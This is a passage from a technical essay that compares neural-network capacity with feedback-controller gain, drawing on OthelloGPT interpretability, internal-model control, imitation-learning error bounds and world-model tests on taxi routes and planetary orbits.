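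However, a model with a tidy representation of numbers has not necessarily learned a general rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined a Llama model with about a billion parameters that had been further trained on arithmetic. A simple classifier could read the last digit of each operand from the model's internal state, but found almost no trace of the last digit of their sum. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of numbers can use them in fundamentally different ways. When models learn addition from scratch, how they split numbers into tokens determines whether the circles appear.

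The evidence therefore supports neither pure heuristics nor a clean algorithm, and it suggests that parameter count matters less than the comparison requires. Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama3, so a nearly ninefold increase in size did not change the kind of mechanism they found.

### Heuristics and a board in OthelloGPT

Addition has no environment that actions can change, so these studies cannot show whether a network has a world model. The board game Othello provides a better test. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on lists of random legal moves, without showing it the board or the rules. It predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy.

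*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that OthelloGPT tracks the board. From the middle layers onwards, a linear probe (a weighted sum of the network's activity) classifies squares as empty, belonging to the player to move or belonging to the opponent with over 99% accuracy. Changing the activity along the probe's directions changes the predicted moves accordingly, so the network uses this information.

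*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the result to seven language models trained on the game, recovering the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) recovered the boards from networks that had each learned more than one variant of the rules.

In 2024, student researchers investigated how OthelloGPT computes the state of the board and found many independent rules, each confined to a small area. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. It does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

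The students also studied how the network chooses legal moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal. In the second half of the network, 610 neurons each detected a set of patterns for one square almost perfectly across 60,000 positions. Switching off a typical neuron of this kind in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 points and barely affected other moves. The students' best guess was that the network uses only heuristics, but they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

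Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron, using the board, the latest move and the latest flips as inputs. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Away from the centre of the board, switching off the neurons for one pattern cut a move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal. The same cut occurred in 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The effect is specific but far from complete, and they infer that the network has other mechanisms too.

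OthelloGPT is therefore not an example of competence without a world model. Its many heuristics update a representation of the board as moves are made, which is at least part of a world model as defined here. The online essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* applies a stricter standard, under which a world model should also work in unfamiliar situations. Large collections of heuristics can fail in such situations, as when a network trained on routes meets a detour. The essay compares OthelloGPT's rules to Ptolemy's epicycles because the rules predict well but are neither compact nor easy to adapt, for example to a 10×10 board.

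The essay also suggests that humans may have to form abstract models because their memory and energy are limited, whereas a large network can store an enormous number of special rules. This would support the comparison with gain, since extra capacity would make an abstract model less necessary.

The transformer's architecture is another possible explanation. A transformer processes each move through a fixed number of layers, and its early layers cannot use the finished board that its later layers computed for the previous move, so it cannot update the board one move at a time, as a person would. Approximate local rules may therefore be a sensible solution for a network of any size. Singh and colleagues also cite work by Dean Hazineh and colleagues, who found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The representation was stronger in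 deeper networks, so added capacity improved the model of the board in that experiment rather than replacing it.

### Adding oscillators to an internal model

Enlarging a controller's internal model has a similar effect. *Approximate Regulation for Nonlinear Systems in Presence of Periodic Disturbances* (Astolfi, Praly and Marconi, 2015) gives a design for a disturbance with a known period but an unknown shape. The controller contains an integrator and M oscillators tuned to the first M multiples of the basic frequency ω, and the error drives all of them.

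An oscillator that receives an input at its own frequency swings wider and wider. If the whole system settles into a repeating motion, the error can therefore contain nothing at the frequencies of the M oscillators. The higher harmonics remain, and they obey the bound

root-mean-square error ≤ R/(ω(M + 1))

where R is a limit on how fast the error can change. In a simulation with a basic frequency of 1 hertz, the peak error fell from 0.235 with no oscillators to 0.074 with one and 0.0049 with five.

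The plant in that simulation is not minimum phase, so it is the kind of plant for which high gain causes problems. However, the guarantee holds only for sufficiently small disturbances, and Astolfi and colleagues do not know how the permitted size depends on M.

A square wave makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Let the draught on the thermostat plant switch between 1 and −1 every π seconds. It is then a sum of odd harmonics:

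d = (4/π)(sin t + (1/3) sin 3t + (1/5) sin 5t + …)

The whole wave has a mean square of 1, of which the jth harmonic (for odd j) contributes 8/(π²j²). An internal model with only the first harmonic therefore leaves a mean square of 1 − 0.811 = 0.189, or a root mean square of 0.44.

| Odd harmonics in the internal model | Uncancelled draught (root mean square) | Room's deviation (root mean square) |
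|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.65 |
| One | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Two | 0.32 | 0.043 |
| Three | 0.26 | 0.024 |

The last column assumes that the oscillators' gains are too small to alter the room's response to the remaining harmonics. The deviation falls faster than the uncancelled draught because the room smooths out high frequencies. For comparison, a proportional gain of 9 leaves a deviation of 0.097 without any information about the period.

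With q odd harmonics, the uncancelled draught is about 0.45/√q, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 2,000 harmonics. This is a power law, like the scaling laws for networks. The worst error, unlike the average, does not shrink as harmonics are added. Every finite sum of harmonics passes through zero at the instant the wave switches, so just before and after that instant it misses by almost 1.

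Comparing capacity to oscillators supports a different conclusion from comparing it to gain. A controller with three oscillators has a model of the square wave's three largest components, and the remaining error comes from the components it leaves out. If parameters in a network work like oscillators, capacity gives the network a partial model, and a small remaining loss is no reason to think that the network has no model.

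An oscillator keeps producing its signal after the error reaches zero, which is what makes it an internal model, but a heuristic need not generate anything. The table that maps c to a push has no memory, so its output stops changing when c does. The circles in language models resemble harmonics only on the surface, because they encode a number as an angle and do not rotate over time. Each added oscillator removes its own harmonic as long as the loop settles, whereas Llama3-8B's arithmetic errors show that having more relevant heuristics does not guarantee a right answer.

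A network can generate signals if its outputs become its next inputs, as happens when a language model writes text. The rule

xₜ₊₁ = 2 cos(ω) xₜ − xₜ₋₁

produces every sinusoid of frequency ω, and a network needs only two weights to implement it. A table with a million cells could approximate the rule, but its rounding errors could build up from step to step. The two-weight network has the exact model and the million-cell table does not, so parameter count is a poor measure of how much of a signal's generator a network contains.

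### The Lipschitz constant

A network also has a property that corresponds directly to gain. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest K for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K|x − y|

for all inputs x and y. It measures the most that the function can magnify a difference between inputs. For the proportional controller u = −kx, it equals k.

As with the table of pushes, the number of parameters does not determine a network's Lipschitz constant. The network f(x) = w₂ max(0, w₁x) has only two weights, but its constant is |w₁w₂|, which is a million when both weights are 1,000. The average of a million units that each compute −10x has a constant of 10. For a deep network, the product of the layers' greatest amplifications is an upper limit on the constant, though the true value is often much lower.

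By the small-gain theorem, a feedback loop is guaranteed to be stable if the network in it has a small enough Lipschitz constant. The thermostat plant does not amplify a disturbance at any frequency, so a network whose constant is below 1, and whose output is zero when x is zero, cannot make the room's temperature oscillate more and more widely, even if its readings arrive late. However, a proportional gain below 1 leaves more than half of a constant disturbance uncorrected. The limit is also stricter than necessary, since with the 0.1-second delay the loop stays stable up to a gain of about 16.

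A large Lipschitz constant does not imply good control. The rules u = −10x and u = 10x have the same constant, but u = 10x pushes the room away from its target. To reduce error as gain does, a network must also change its output in the right direction.

A small training error does not keep the constant low either. Joining neighbouring entries in the table for d = c with straight lines should give a slope of −1. If each entry is wrong by up to 0.01, neighbouring entries can differ by an extra 0.02 over a distance of 2/N, which can make the line steeper by as much as 0.01N. That is 1 for a hundred cells and 10,000 for a million. The pushes are still almost right everywhere, but a larger table that fits small errors in its data can be far steeper than the function it is meant to learn.

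More parameters can also make a smoother fit possible. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions on the data and the weights, a network with P parameters that closely fits n noisy examples of m numbers each must have a Lipschitz constant at least on the order of √(nm/P), a minimum that falls as P grows. This is compatible with the table, which shows how steep a network might become, because the theorem limits only how smooth one can be.

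The Lipschitz constant of a network that labels photographs limits how much a small change in the image can alter the score for each label. Like a high gain in the heater, a high constant can make the network sensitive to noise, but it does not reduce the network's errors because there is no feedback loop.

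## Tuning a controller in the loop and training a network on fixed data

A proportional controller has one setting, its gain, so an engineer can watch the running loop and tell whether to raise or lower it. A network may have billions of parameters, and increasing them all together does not reliably improve its performance. Training usually sets them from recorded examples instead.

### A gain that raises itself

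Because gains have an order, a very simple rule can choose one. Take a plant that runs away when left alone:

x' = ax + u

Here a is positive but unknown. Under u = −kx the plant becomes x' = (a − k)x, which settles only if k is greater than a. An engineer who does not know a cannot calculate a safe gain, but can let the error raise it:

u = −kx, k' = x²

The gain grows as long as x differs from zero. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, give a short proof that this works. The rate of change of x² is 2xx' = 2(a − k)x², and since x² = k', this equals 2(a − k)k'. If k starts at zero and x at x₀, integrating gives

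x² = x₀² + 2ak − k²

The left side cannot be negative, so k cannot exceed a + √(a² + x₀²). Since k never decreases and is bounded above, it must converge, and this requires x to tend to zero. The gain k therefore converges to exactly that bound.

With a = 1 and x₀ = 1, the deviation peaks at 1.4 and the gain ends at 2.4. With a = 5 and the same x₀, the same rule gives a peak deviation of 5.1 and a final gain of 10.1. The final gain depends on x₀ as well as a, so it is not an estimate of a, and the controller has not identified the plant.

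The rule relies on the high-gain property, which means that every gain above some threshold stabilises the loop, so overshooting the threshold does no harm. *Adaptive and non-adaptive control without identification* (Ilchmann and Ryan, 2006) states this property for linear minimum-phase plants in which the input acts directly on the output's rate of change, in a known direction.

A variant works even when the direction of the control's effect is unknown. If the heater is wired backwards, u = −kx pushes x further from zero at every positive gain. Stephen Morse conjectured in 1983 that no smooth adaptive controller could handle both wirings, and Roger Nussbaum disproved this the same year. One Nussbaum-type controller is u = k² cos(k) x, again with k' = x². As k rises, the multiplier k² cos(k) alternates between positive and negative values of growing size, until a swing in the right direction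 brings x to zero and k stops rising.

### Constant disturbances and the dead zone

A constant draught defeats the rule k' = x². On the thermostat plant, x' = −(1 + k)x + d. If k settled at some value, x would settle at d/(1 + k), which is not zero, so k would go on rising. Once k changes slowly, x stays close to d/(1 + k), so k' is about d²/(1 + k)² and

(1 + k)³ ≈ 3d²t

With d = 1, the gain passes 9 after five or six minutes and 99 after almost four days. The deviation tends to zero only because the gain tends to infinity. Berger and colleagues solve a similar case exactly, for the plant x' = u + d and a disturbance that approaches 3. The deviation is (1 + t)^(−1/3) and the gain is 3((1 + t)^(1/3) − 1), and they consider such a gain impractical. Measurement noise also makes the gain grow without bound, because its square never averages to zero.

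In the room whose thermometer reads 0.1 seconds late, the gain reaches the stability limit of about 16.35 within half an hour. The temperature then starts to oscillate, which increases x² and makes the gain rise faster.

The remedy is a dead zone. The designer picks a tolerance λ, and the gain rises only while the deviation is outside it:

k' = |x| max(|x| − λ, 0)

With d = 1, λ = 0.1 and a room that starts on target, the gain climbs towards 9, where d/(1 + k) equals the tolerance λ. For a draught of any shape up to size D, a calculation like the one above shows that k never exceeds 2(D/λ − 1), which is 18 when D = 1. The controller does not need D as an input.

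Control theorists call this λ-tracking. It achieves practical regulation without an internal model for every target signal that is bounded and has a bounded rate of change. Ilchmann and Ryan cite an experiment that used it to regulate the acidity of a biogas reactor. For plants with the high-gain property, λ-tracking supports Premise 1 of the comparison better than the thermostat's formula did, because the controller finds a sufficient gain by itself.

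Delay still limits the gain when the rule has a dead zone, so searching upwards is safe only where a higher gain does no harm. In the room with the late thermometer, a tolerance of 0.05 requires a gain of 19, and the rule will destabilise the loop before reaching that gain.

Funnel control also lets the gain fall. The designer specifies the largest permitted error at each moment, 1/φ, and sets the gain to k = φ/(1 − (φx)²), which becomes large only as the error x nears that limit. With a permitted error of 0.2 and a steady draught of size 1, the thermostat plant settles at an error of 0.117 and the gain settles at 7.6. When the draught stops, the gain returns to 5.

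### Learning from an expert's records

Suppose the engineer instead records a skilled operator at the heater and trains a network to reproduce the operator's pushes. This is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. The operator keeps the room close to its target, so a table built from the records has entries near x = 0 but perhaps no tested response at x = 0.5, which the room could reach after a few poor pushes.

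*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a learned policy can perform than the expert it imitates. A policy is a rule that maps the current state to an action. Let ε be the probability, at each step, that the learned policy chooses a different action from the expert's, measured on states the expert visits. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the learned policy's total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, which is already the maximum possible loss over 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing.

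Actual losses can be smaller than the bound and still be serious. For example, a car on a narrow road might go into a ditch at its first mistake and stay there for the rest of the journey. The probability that the car is in the ditch by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t, and adding these probabilities over all steps gives the expected number of steps it spends there.

| Steps (ε = 0.01) | Every mistake corrected at once | First mistake permanent | Bound T²ε |
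|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Making the journey ten times longer makes the expected damage about 70 times greater. A mistake doesn't have to be permanent to cause later errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example from sequence prediction whose formula fits a process in which a mistake makes later outputs wrong until another mistake happens to reverse it. With the same numbers, the formula gives about 29 wrong outputs.

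Their own method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. In the heater example, if the policy lets the room drift to 0.5, the operator supplies the right push for 0.5.

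The guarantee for DAgger replaces T²ε with roughly uTε, where ε is the error on the states that the learned policies themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If u = 5 and ε is still 0.01, the extra cost over 100 steps is about 5. In the ditch example, u is close to 100 and DAgger offers no improvement, because the expert cannot get the car out either. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., and it outperformed earlier approaches in both. Its main practical drawback is that an expert has to stay available through many rounds of training.

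Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that the quadratic penalty depends partly on whether one measures error over single steps or, as they did, over whole trajectories. If q is the probability that the policy departs from a deterministic expert at least once in an episode, the extra cost is at most Tq. A network that uses the same parameters at every step gets T examples from each demonstration, so q need not grow with T. The extra cost then grows only in proportion to T, or not at all if the total cost of an episode stays within a fixed range. Both results require a network that can represent the expert's policy and a suitable loss, such as the −ln p that language models use.

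The ditch example is consistent with this result. A per-step error of 0.01 still produces 37 bad steps out of 100, but with the same number of demonstrations, the per-step error should fall as the task gets longer. If q = 0.01 over 100 steps, the per-step error is about 0.0001.

### Continuous actions

These results are based on how often the policy matches the expert exactly, which makes sense for chess moves or words. But a heater can run at any power, and a setting of 0.8001 instead of 0.8 would count as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can bring its average error down to about 1/n with n examples and still almost never match the expert exactly, in which case ε in the formula T²ε would be close to 1.

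They prove that small errors can grow exponentially in this setting, even if the plant settles both on its own and under the expert's control. For some such plants, any smooth, memoryless policy has an error in use over T steps of at least C · 1.05^T times its training error, where C is a constant, up to a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. This holds even if the policy adds random noise, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the state. An error of 0.01 that grows by 5% per step reaches about 1.3 after 100 steps.

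A one-variable example conveys the reason. Let the plant be

xₜ₊₁ = ±1.05xₜ + uₜ

where the sign is fixed but unknown. The expert holds x at zero, so the records contain no evidence of the sign. Near zero, a smooth policy that reproduces them behaves like u = kx. Each step then multiplies a small error by k + 1.05 or k − 1.05, and whatever k is, at least one of these has a size of 1.05 or more.

This plant is unstable without control, but the theorem also covers stable plants. The theorem's proof uses a pair of two-dimensional plants, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own plant but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations do not show which plant is the real one. Applying no control would be safe in both plants, but it would imitate the expert poorly.

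Nussbaum's controller is not given the sign either, but k keeps responding to x while the plant runs, so the error caused by a wrong sign leads to its correction. Adding this kind of memory does not solve the problem of learning from demonstrations in general. If the plant may be unstable without control, the growth factor can be 2^T, which turns 0.01 into more than 1 in seven steps. In the worst case, no method that learns from the expert's ordinary demonstrations alone can avoid this, even if its policies have memory. The theorem requires a plant with many state variables, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

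Simchowitz and colleagues also trained policies on one of their difficult stable plants. During training, the error on held-out records fell while the error when the policies controlled the plant rose, and random pushes did better than every learned policy. They designed this plant to be hard, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. As with the neural controllers that Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues simulated, a good fit to the data did not ensure good control, contrary to Premise 2, in which a small loss counts as good performance.

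Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations can prevent errors from growing exponentially, without querying the expert again. The noise knocks the system off course, so the records include the expert's recoveries. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly.

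Their other remedy, action chunking, goes against the lesson of the thermostat. The policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out without using new measurements. If the plant settles by itself, errors fade during each chunk, whereas constant feedback through a slightly wrong policy could amplify them. Feedback helps only if the policy responds to deviations in roughly the right way, and records of an expert who hardly deviates may not show the correct response.

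### Gains computed from a plant model

One objection is that tuning in the loop does not separate a gain from a heuristic, because engineers often choose a gain without touching the running plant. The formula k ≥ D/ε − 1 and the stability limits for late readings, for example, both came from equations.

That is correct, but the equations specify how a push changes x, and hence how a mistake now affects the next measurement. A record of good behaviour may lack this information. An engineer can use it to test a loop on paper, and a learner could do the same. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew the plant could prevent compounding errors by considering only policies that stabilise it, though the search might take a lot of computation.

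The value of a gain set in this way depends on a model of the plant, even though the finished controller contains no model. A controller that works well without containing a model may therefore still have needed one during its design.

If the model is wrong, the calculated gain will be wrong too. Suppose the real heater has half its rated strength, so that x' = −x + 0.5u + d. A gain of 9 then leaves a deviation of 0.18 instead of 0.1 for d = 1. The engineer can see this once the loop is running and raise the gain to 18.

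### Reinforcement learning in the loop

Many networks also train in the loop. In reinforcement learning, a network acts in a real or simulated environment, and training adjusts it to raise the score its actions receive. Developers of language models commonly add reinforcement learning after training on recorded text, so "fitted to fixed data" describes only part of how these models are trained.

With a single parameter, reinforcement learning is the same activity as tuning a gain. Let the thermostat's cost be x² + ru², where r is the price of heating or cooling effort. For d = 1, the settled room costs

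(1 + rk²)/(1 + k)²

and this is lowest at k = 1/r. If r = 0.1, trying different gains and keeping the cheaper ones leads to k = 10, without a plant equation or a recorded expert.

A network trained this way is trained on the states that its own mistakes produce, as with DAgger, but needs no expert to label them. The argument about compounding errors therefore no longer applies in its original form. Offline reinforcement learning is an exception because it learns from a fixed record of actions and scores, and the lower bounds for continuous actions also apply to it.

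Loop training still has to find more values when the policy has more parameters. If the policy is a table with one push for each room reading, a trial with the room at 0.1 tunes only the entry for 0.1. The entry for 0.5 stays untested until the room reaches 0.5, which happens less often as the policy improves.

### The learning rate as a gain

Training is a feedback loop even when the data are fixed. Gradient descent, the basic training method, measures how the loss changes with each parameter and moves the parameter the other way. The learning rate η is the factor that turns the measured slope into a step, so it acts as a gain. For one parameter θ with loss ½hθ², the slope is hθ and the curvature is h, and each step gives

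θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)θₜ

The parameter approaches its best value, zero, only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, so η must be below 2/h. With h = 10, a learning rate of 0.05 halves the error at each step, and a rate of 0.1 removes it in one step. At 0.25, the error changes sign and grows by half at each step, so after ten steps it is 58 times larger. As in the thermostat with a late reading, too strong a correction produces growing oscillations. The ideal continuous version, θ' = −ηhθ, has no such limit, and neither does the thermostat without delay.

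The curvature of a network's loss changes during training. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) tracks the sharpness, the greatest curvature in any direction, when training uses the whole dataset at every step. The sharpness typically rises until it is near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a learning rate of 0.01 leads to a sharpness of about 200. *Self-Stabilization* (2022) describes the same pattern and notes that the classical rule for choosing a learning rate does not predict how networks behave. Most practical training uses a small sample of the data at each step, and the equivalent limit there is less clear. The 2/η threshold is therefore exact for a quadratic loss but only a partial guide to real networks.

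Gradient descent resembles integral action more than proportional control. The parameters are a running total of past corrections, so they stop changing only where the slope is zero. If the best value of θ moves by r at each step, θ lags behind it by r/(ηh), much as the thermostat's memory leaves an error of r/c when the draught grows steadily. With r = 0.01, η = 0.05 and h = 10, the lag is 0.02.

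The internal model principle has a counterpart in optimization. *The Internal Model Principle of Time-Varying Optimization* (2024) proves that an algorithm that receives only values of the slope must contain a model of how the problem changes over time to track a moving optimum exactly. *Feedback Optimization of Dynamical Systems in Time-Varying Environments* (Bianchin and Van Scoy, 2025) proves a similar result for algorithms that steer a running plant towards a moving optimum. With a fixed dataset the optimum doesn't move, so the algorithm needs only a model of a constant, which the running total already provides.

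The model in these theorems is part of the training algorithm and describes how the optimum moves. The trained network need not contain this model, and the model need not describe the environment in which the network will act. The loop also corrects only the error it measures. Gradient descent on the operator's records reduces the difference between the network's outputs and the operator's pushes, regardless of how the room would respond under the network's control.

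### The part of the difference that remains

Training on a fixed dataset does not fundamentally distinguish heuristics from gains, because an engineer can calculate a gain in advance and a developer can train a network in the loop or on records that include recoveries. A network trained only on smooth expert performance has a specific weakness because its data lack recoveries, not because of its capacity.

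The more lasting difference is how much can be inferred from one test. If the ideal thermostat plant deviates by 0.1 under a draught of 1 at k = 9, it will deviate by 0.5 under a draught of 5 at the same gain, because the plant is linear and a single number determines its response to every draught. A good result from one entry in a table doesn't show that the other entries are good. A network may generalise from the tested cases to the rest, but only if it has learned the structure that connects them.

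## Specified disturbances and unspecified data distributions

Developers usually test a network on many examples and report the average result. A regulation theorem instead gives a guarantee for every signal in a class the designer has specified.

Bin and colleagues define the class as the family of signals that the exosystem w' = s(w) generates, and they require the error to tend to zero uniformly across it. For any tolerance, there is therefore a single time after which the error stays within that tolerance for every signal in the class. Take the thermostat with k = c = 1, a room that starts on target with the memory at zero, and a constant draught d of size up to 1. The deviation is d·t·e^(−t), which stays within 0.01 after 6.5 seconds for every draught in the class, regardless of how common each one is.

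Suppose a developer tests a network on 10,000 new examples, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each, and finds an average loss of 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is within 0.014 of this figure with 95% confidence. This holds only if the test examples are independent draws from the distribution that the network will meet in use. For text or photographs from the internet, nobody has specified that distribution. Even when the condition holds, a network with an average loss of 0.01 could fail completely on 1% of inputs.

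The table of pushes for the draught d = c has a hundred cells, and its examples run from c = −1 to c = 1. When c rises to 3 on a windy day, the table's last cell gives a push of −0.99, so the room settles 2.01 from its target. Feedback with k = 99 leaves a deviation of 0.03 for the same draught.

A network could do better than the table by learning the rule u = −c, which is right for every c. But a rule whose output stops changing once c passes ±1 fits the same examples equally well, and at c = 3 the two rules differ by 2. Which rule the network learns therefore depends on its architecture and how it was trained.

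The relationship between c and the draught can also change. If someone opens a window and the draught becomes d = 2c, the table now leaves a deviation of about 1 at c = 1, while feedback leaves 0.02. Checking the inputs for unusual values would not reveal this problem, because c = 1 is still a familiar input.

### What a controller has to assume

The comparison at d = 3 favours feedback because it assumes that the heater's output can reach almost 3. If the maximum output is 1, the controller reaches that limit and the room settles 2 away from its target, about as far as with the table. With this heater, a gain of 99 achieves the expected accuracy only for steady draughts up to about 1.01, which is almost the same range as the table's examples.

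High gain therefore has a limited range too, but the engineer can calculate it from the heater's rating. Within that range, the engineer can still use a bound on the disturbance's size instead of an exosystem, along with a bound on how quickly it changes if the loop has delay.

A network's error outside its training data can also have a bound. If the draught changes by at most 1 per unit of c, and the network's Lipschitz constant is K, then the error in the push can exceed the error at the nearest training example by at most (1 + K)r, where r is the distance to that example. The table is flat past its last cell, so K = 0 there, and at c = 3 the bound almost equals the actual error. Using this bound requires knowing how fast the right answer can change, which nobody knows for most tasks given to networks.

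The internal model is the part of a controller that needs a specified class of disturbances. Suppose the designer adds an oscillator tuned to ω = 1 to the proportional controller with k = 1, and drives it with the error at a gain of 1. The oscillator eliminates the effect of the disturbance d = sin t. If the disturbance's actual frequency is 1.1, a swing of 0.22 remains, compared with 0.44 without the oscillator. At a frequency of 2, the oscillator increases the swing from 0.35 to 0.42.

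Exact regulation also requires a specified class of plants. In the linear theory, the error still goes to zero after any change that keeps the plant linear and the loop stable. For nonlinear plants, Bin and colleagues report a proof that no finite-dimensional controller can guarantee zero error under unstructured perturbations, meaning arbitrary small changes to the plant's equations.

A small change to the thermostat conveys the difficulty. Let w = sin t, and suppose that the draught's effect on the room changes from w to w + 0.1w³. Because

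sin³ t = (3 sin t − sin 3t)/4

the heater now has to cancel a component with frequency 3 and amplitude 0.025, which the oscillator cannot generate. The designer could add a second oscillator for it, but a w⁵ term would then introduce frequency 5, and an arbitrary change could introduce infinitely many frequencies. No finite bank of oscillators covers them all.

Control theory therefore also loses its exact guarantee when the class of disturbances is left unspecified. The practical loss may be small. In this example, the controller with one oscillator leaves a swing of about 0.008. Bin and colleagues say the goal of zero error is often "quite idealistic" and suggest either approximate designs or infinite-dimensional internal models. They also point out that a claim of robustness has to specify which property should survive changes to the plant and how to measure the size of those changes.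 Claims that a network is robust to distribution shift often leave out both.

### Taxi routes with detours

A high average score can require very little knowledge. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

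Their main experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn, given its origin, destination and turns so far. One model learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. Another learned from 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, computed after randomly altering street lengths. A third learned from 91 million random walks. Without detours, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

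The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked least likely. A route to the destination always remained available. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
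| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. If the test routes were similar, about 32% of them would have at least one detour, given a 1% chance of a detour at each turn. The share of valid routes fell by 33 points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the first model fail.

Extra capacity did not help with detours. The model trained on noisy shortest routes coped no better than the model trained on shortest routes, although it had 1.5 billion parameters, about 17 times as many, and far more data. The random-walk model was the same size as the noisy-route model, but its training data covered many more situations, including ones that a sensible driver would avoid. It also had nearly three times as much data, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the kind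 of data from the effect of the amount.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that even the random-walk model was far from recovering the street map. When they reconstructed a map from the model's routes, they had to add streets with impossible orientations. They also tested pairs of routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations should be possible after both routes, but the model scored only 0.50 out of 1 on this test.

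In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute this conclusion for the random-walk model. They found that the model has a distinct representation for each intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these representations identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy. When they replaced one intersection's representation with another's, the model usually chose the turn that would have been right at the new position. For 94% of intersections, it did so in more than half of the cases. The model therefore has a fairly accurate map and uses it to choose turns.

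On this account, the model fails because its representations of thousands of intersections overlap. When the signal for the current position is weak, the model may act as if the taxi were somewhere else. The signal was weakest when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the states in a test with random origins and destinations. A model could fail on all of them and lose only 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy in training.

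When Beckmann and colleagues continually strengthened the signal for the correct position, success on their version of the 75% detour test rose from 63% to 72%. This increase supports their explanation, but the network still failed 28% of the time. A network with the same number of layers and about a quarter of the width succeeded 77.5% of the time, so greater capacity does not explain good performance here either.

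Their reply does not work for the models trained on shortest routes, in which only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections met the 90% standard. Premise 2 requires a competent network that lacks an accurate world model, and these models come close to being one, although they do have an internal compass that indicates the direction of the destination. They were competent only on the distribution they were trained on, a restriction that a high-gain controller does not have.

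### Planets and the law of gravity

Orbits are a cleaner case because a known equation generates them. Newton's law of gravity acts as an exosystem, and each choice of masses, positions and velocities gives one orbit in the class. A network could predict these orbits well without learning the equation.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, so the typical error was less than 1% of the spread in positions. They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had already learned Newtonian mechanics.

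The predicted forces were inaccurate. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the predictions implied. They got a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so it did not depend on the distance between the planet and the sun. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced the correct law every time.

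In the same study, networks trained on Othello showed a similar pattern. After further training to output the board, they often predicted a wrong board that still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had recovered as much of the board as the original task required.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure on orbits largely to how the transformer's input was encoded. The earlier study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own vector, initially unrelated to the vectors of neighbouring bins. After training, the best linear readout of position from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86. In smaller experiments, fewer bins and more data improved the readout, but lengthening the vectors helped only up to about eight dimensions.

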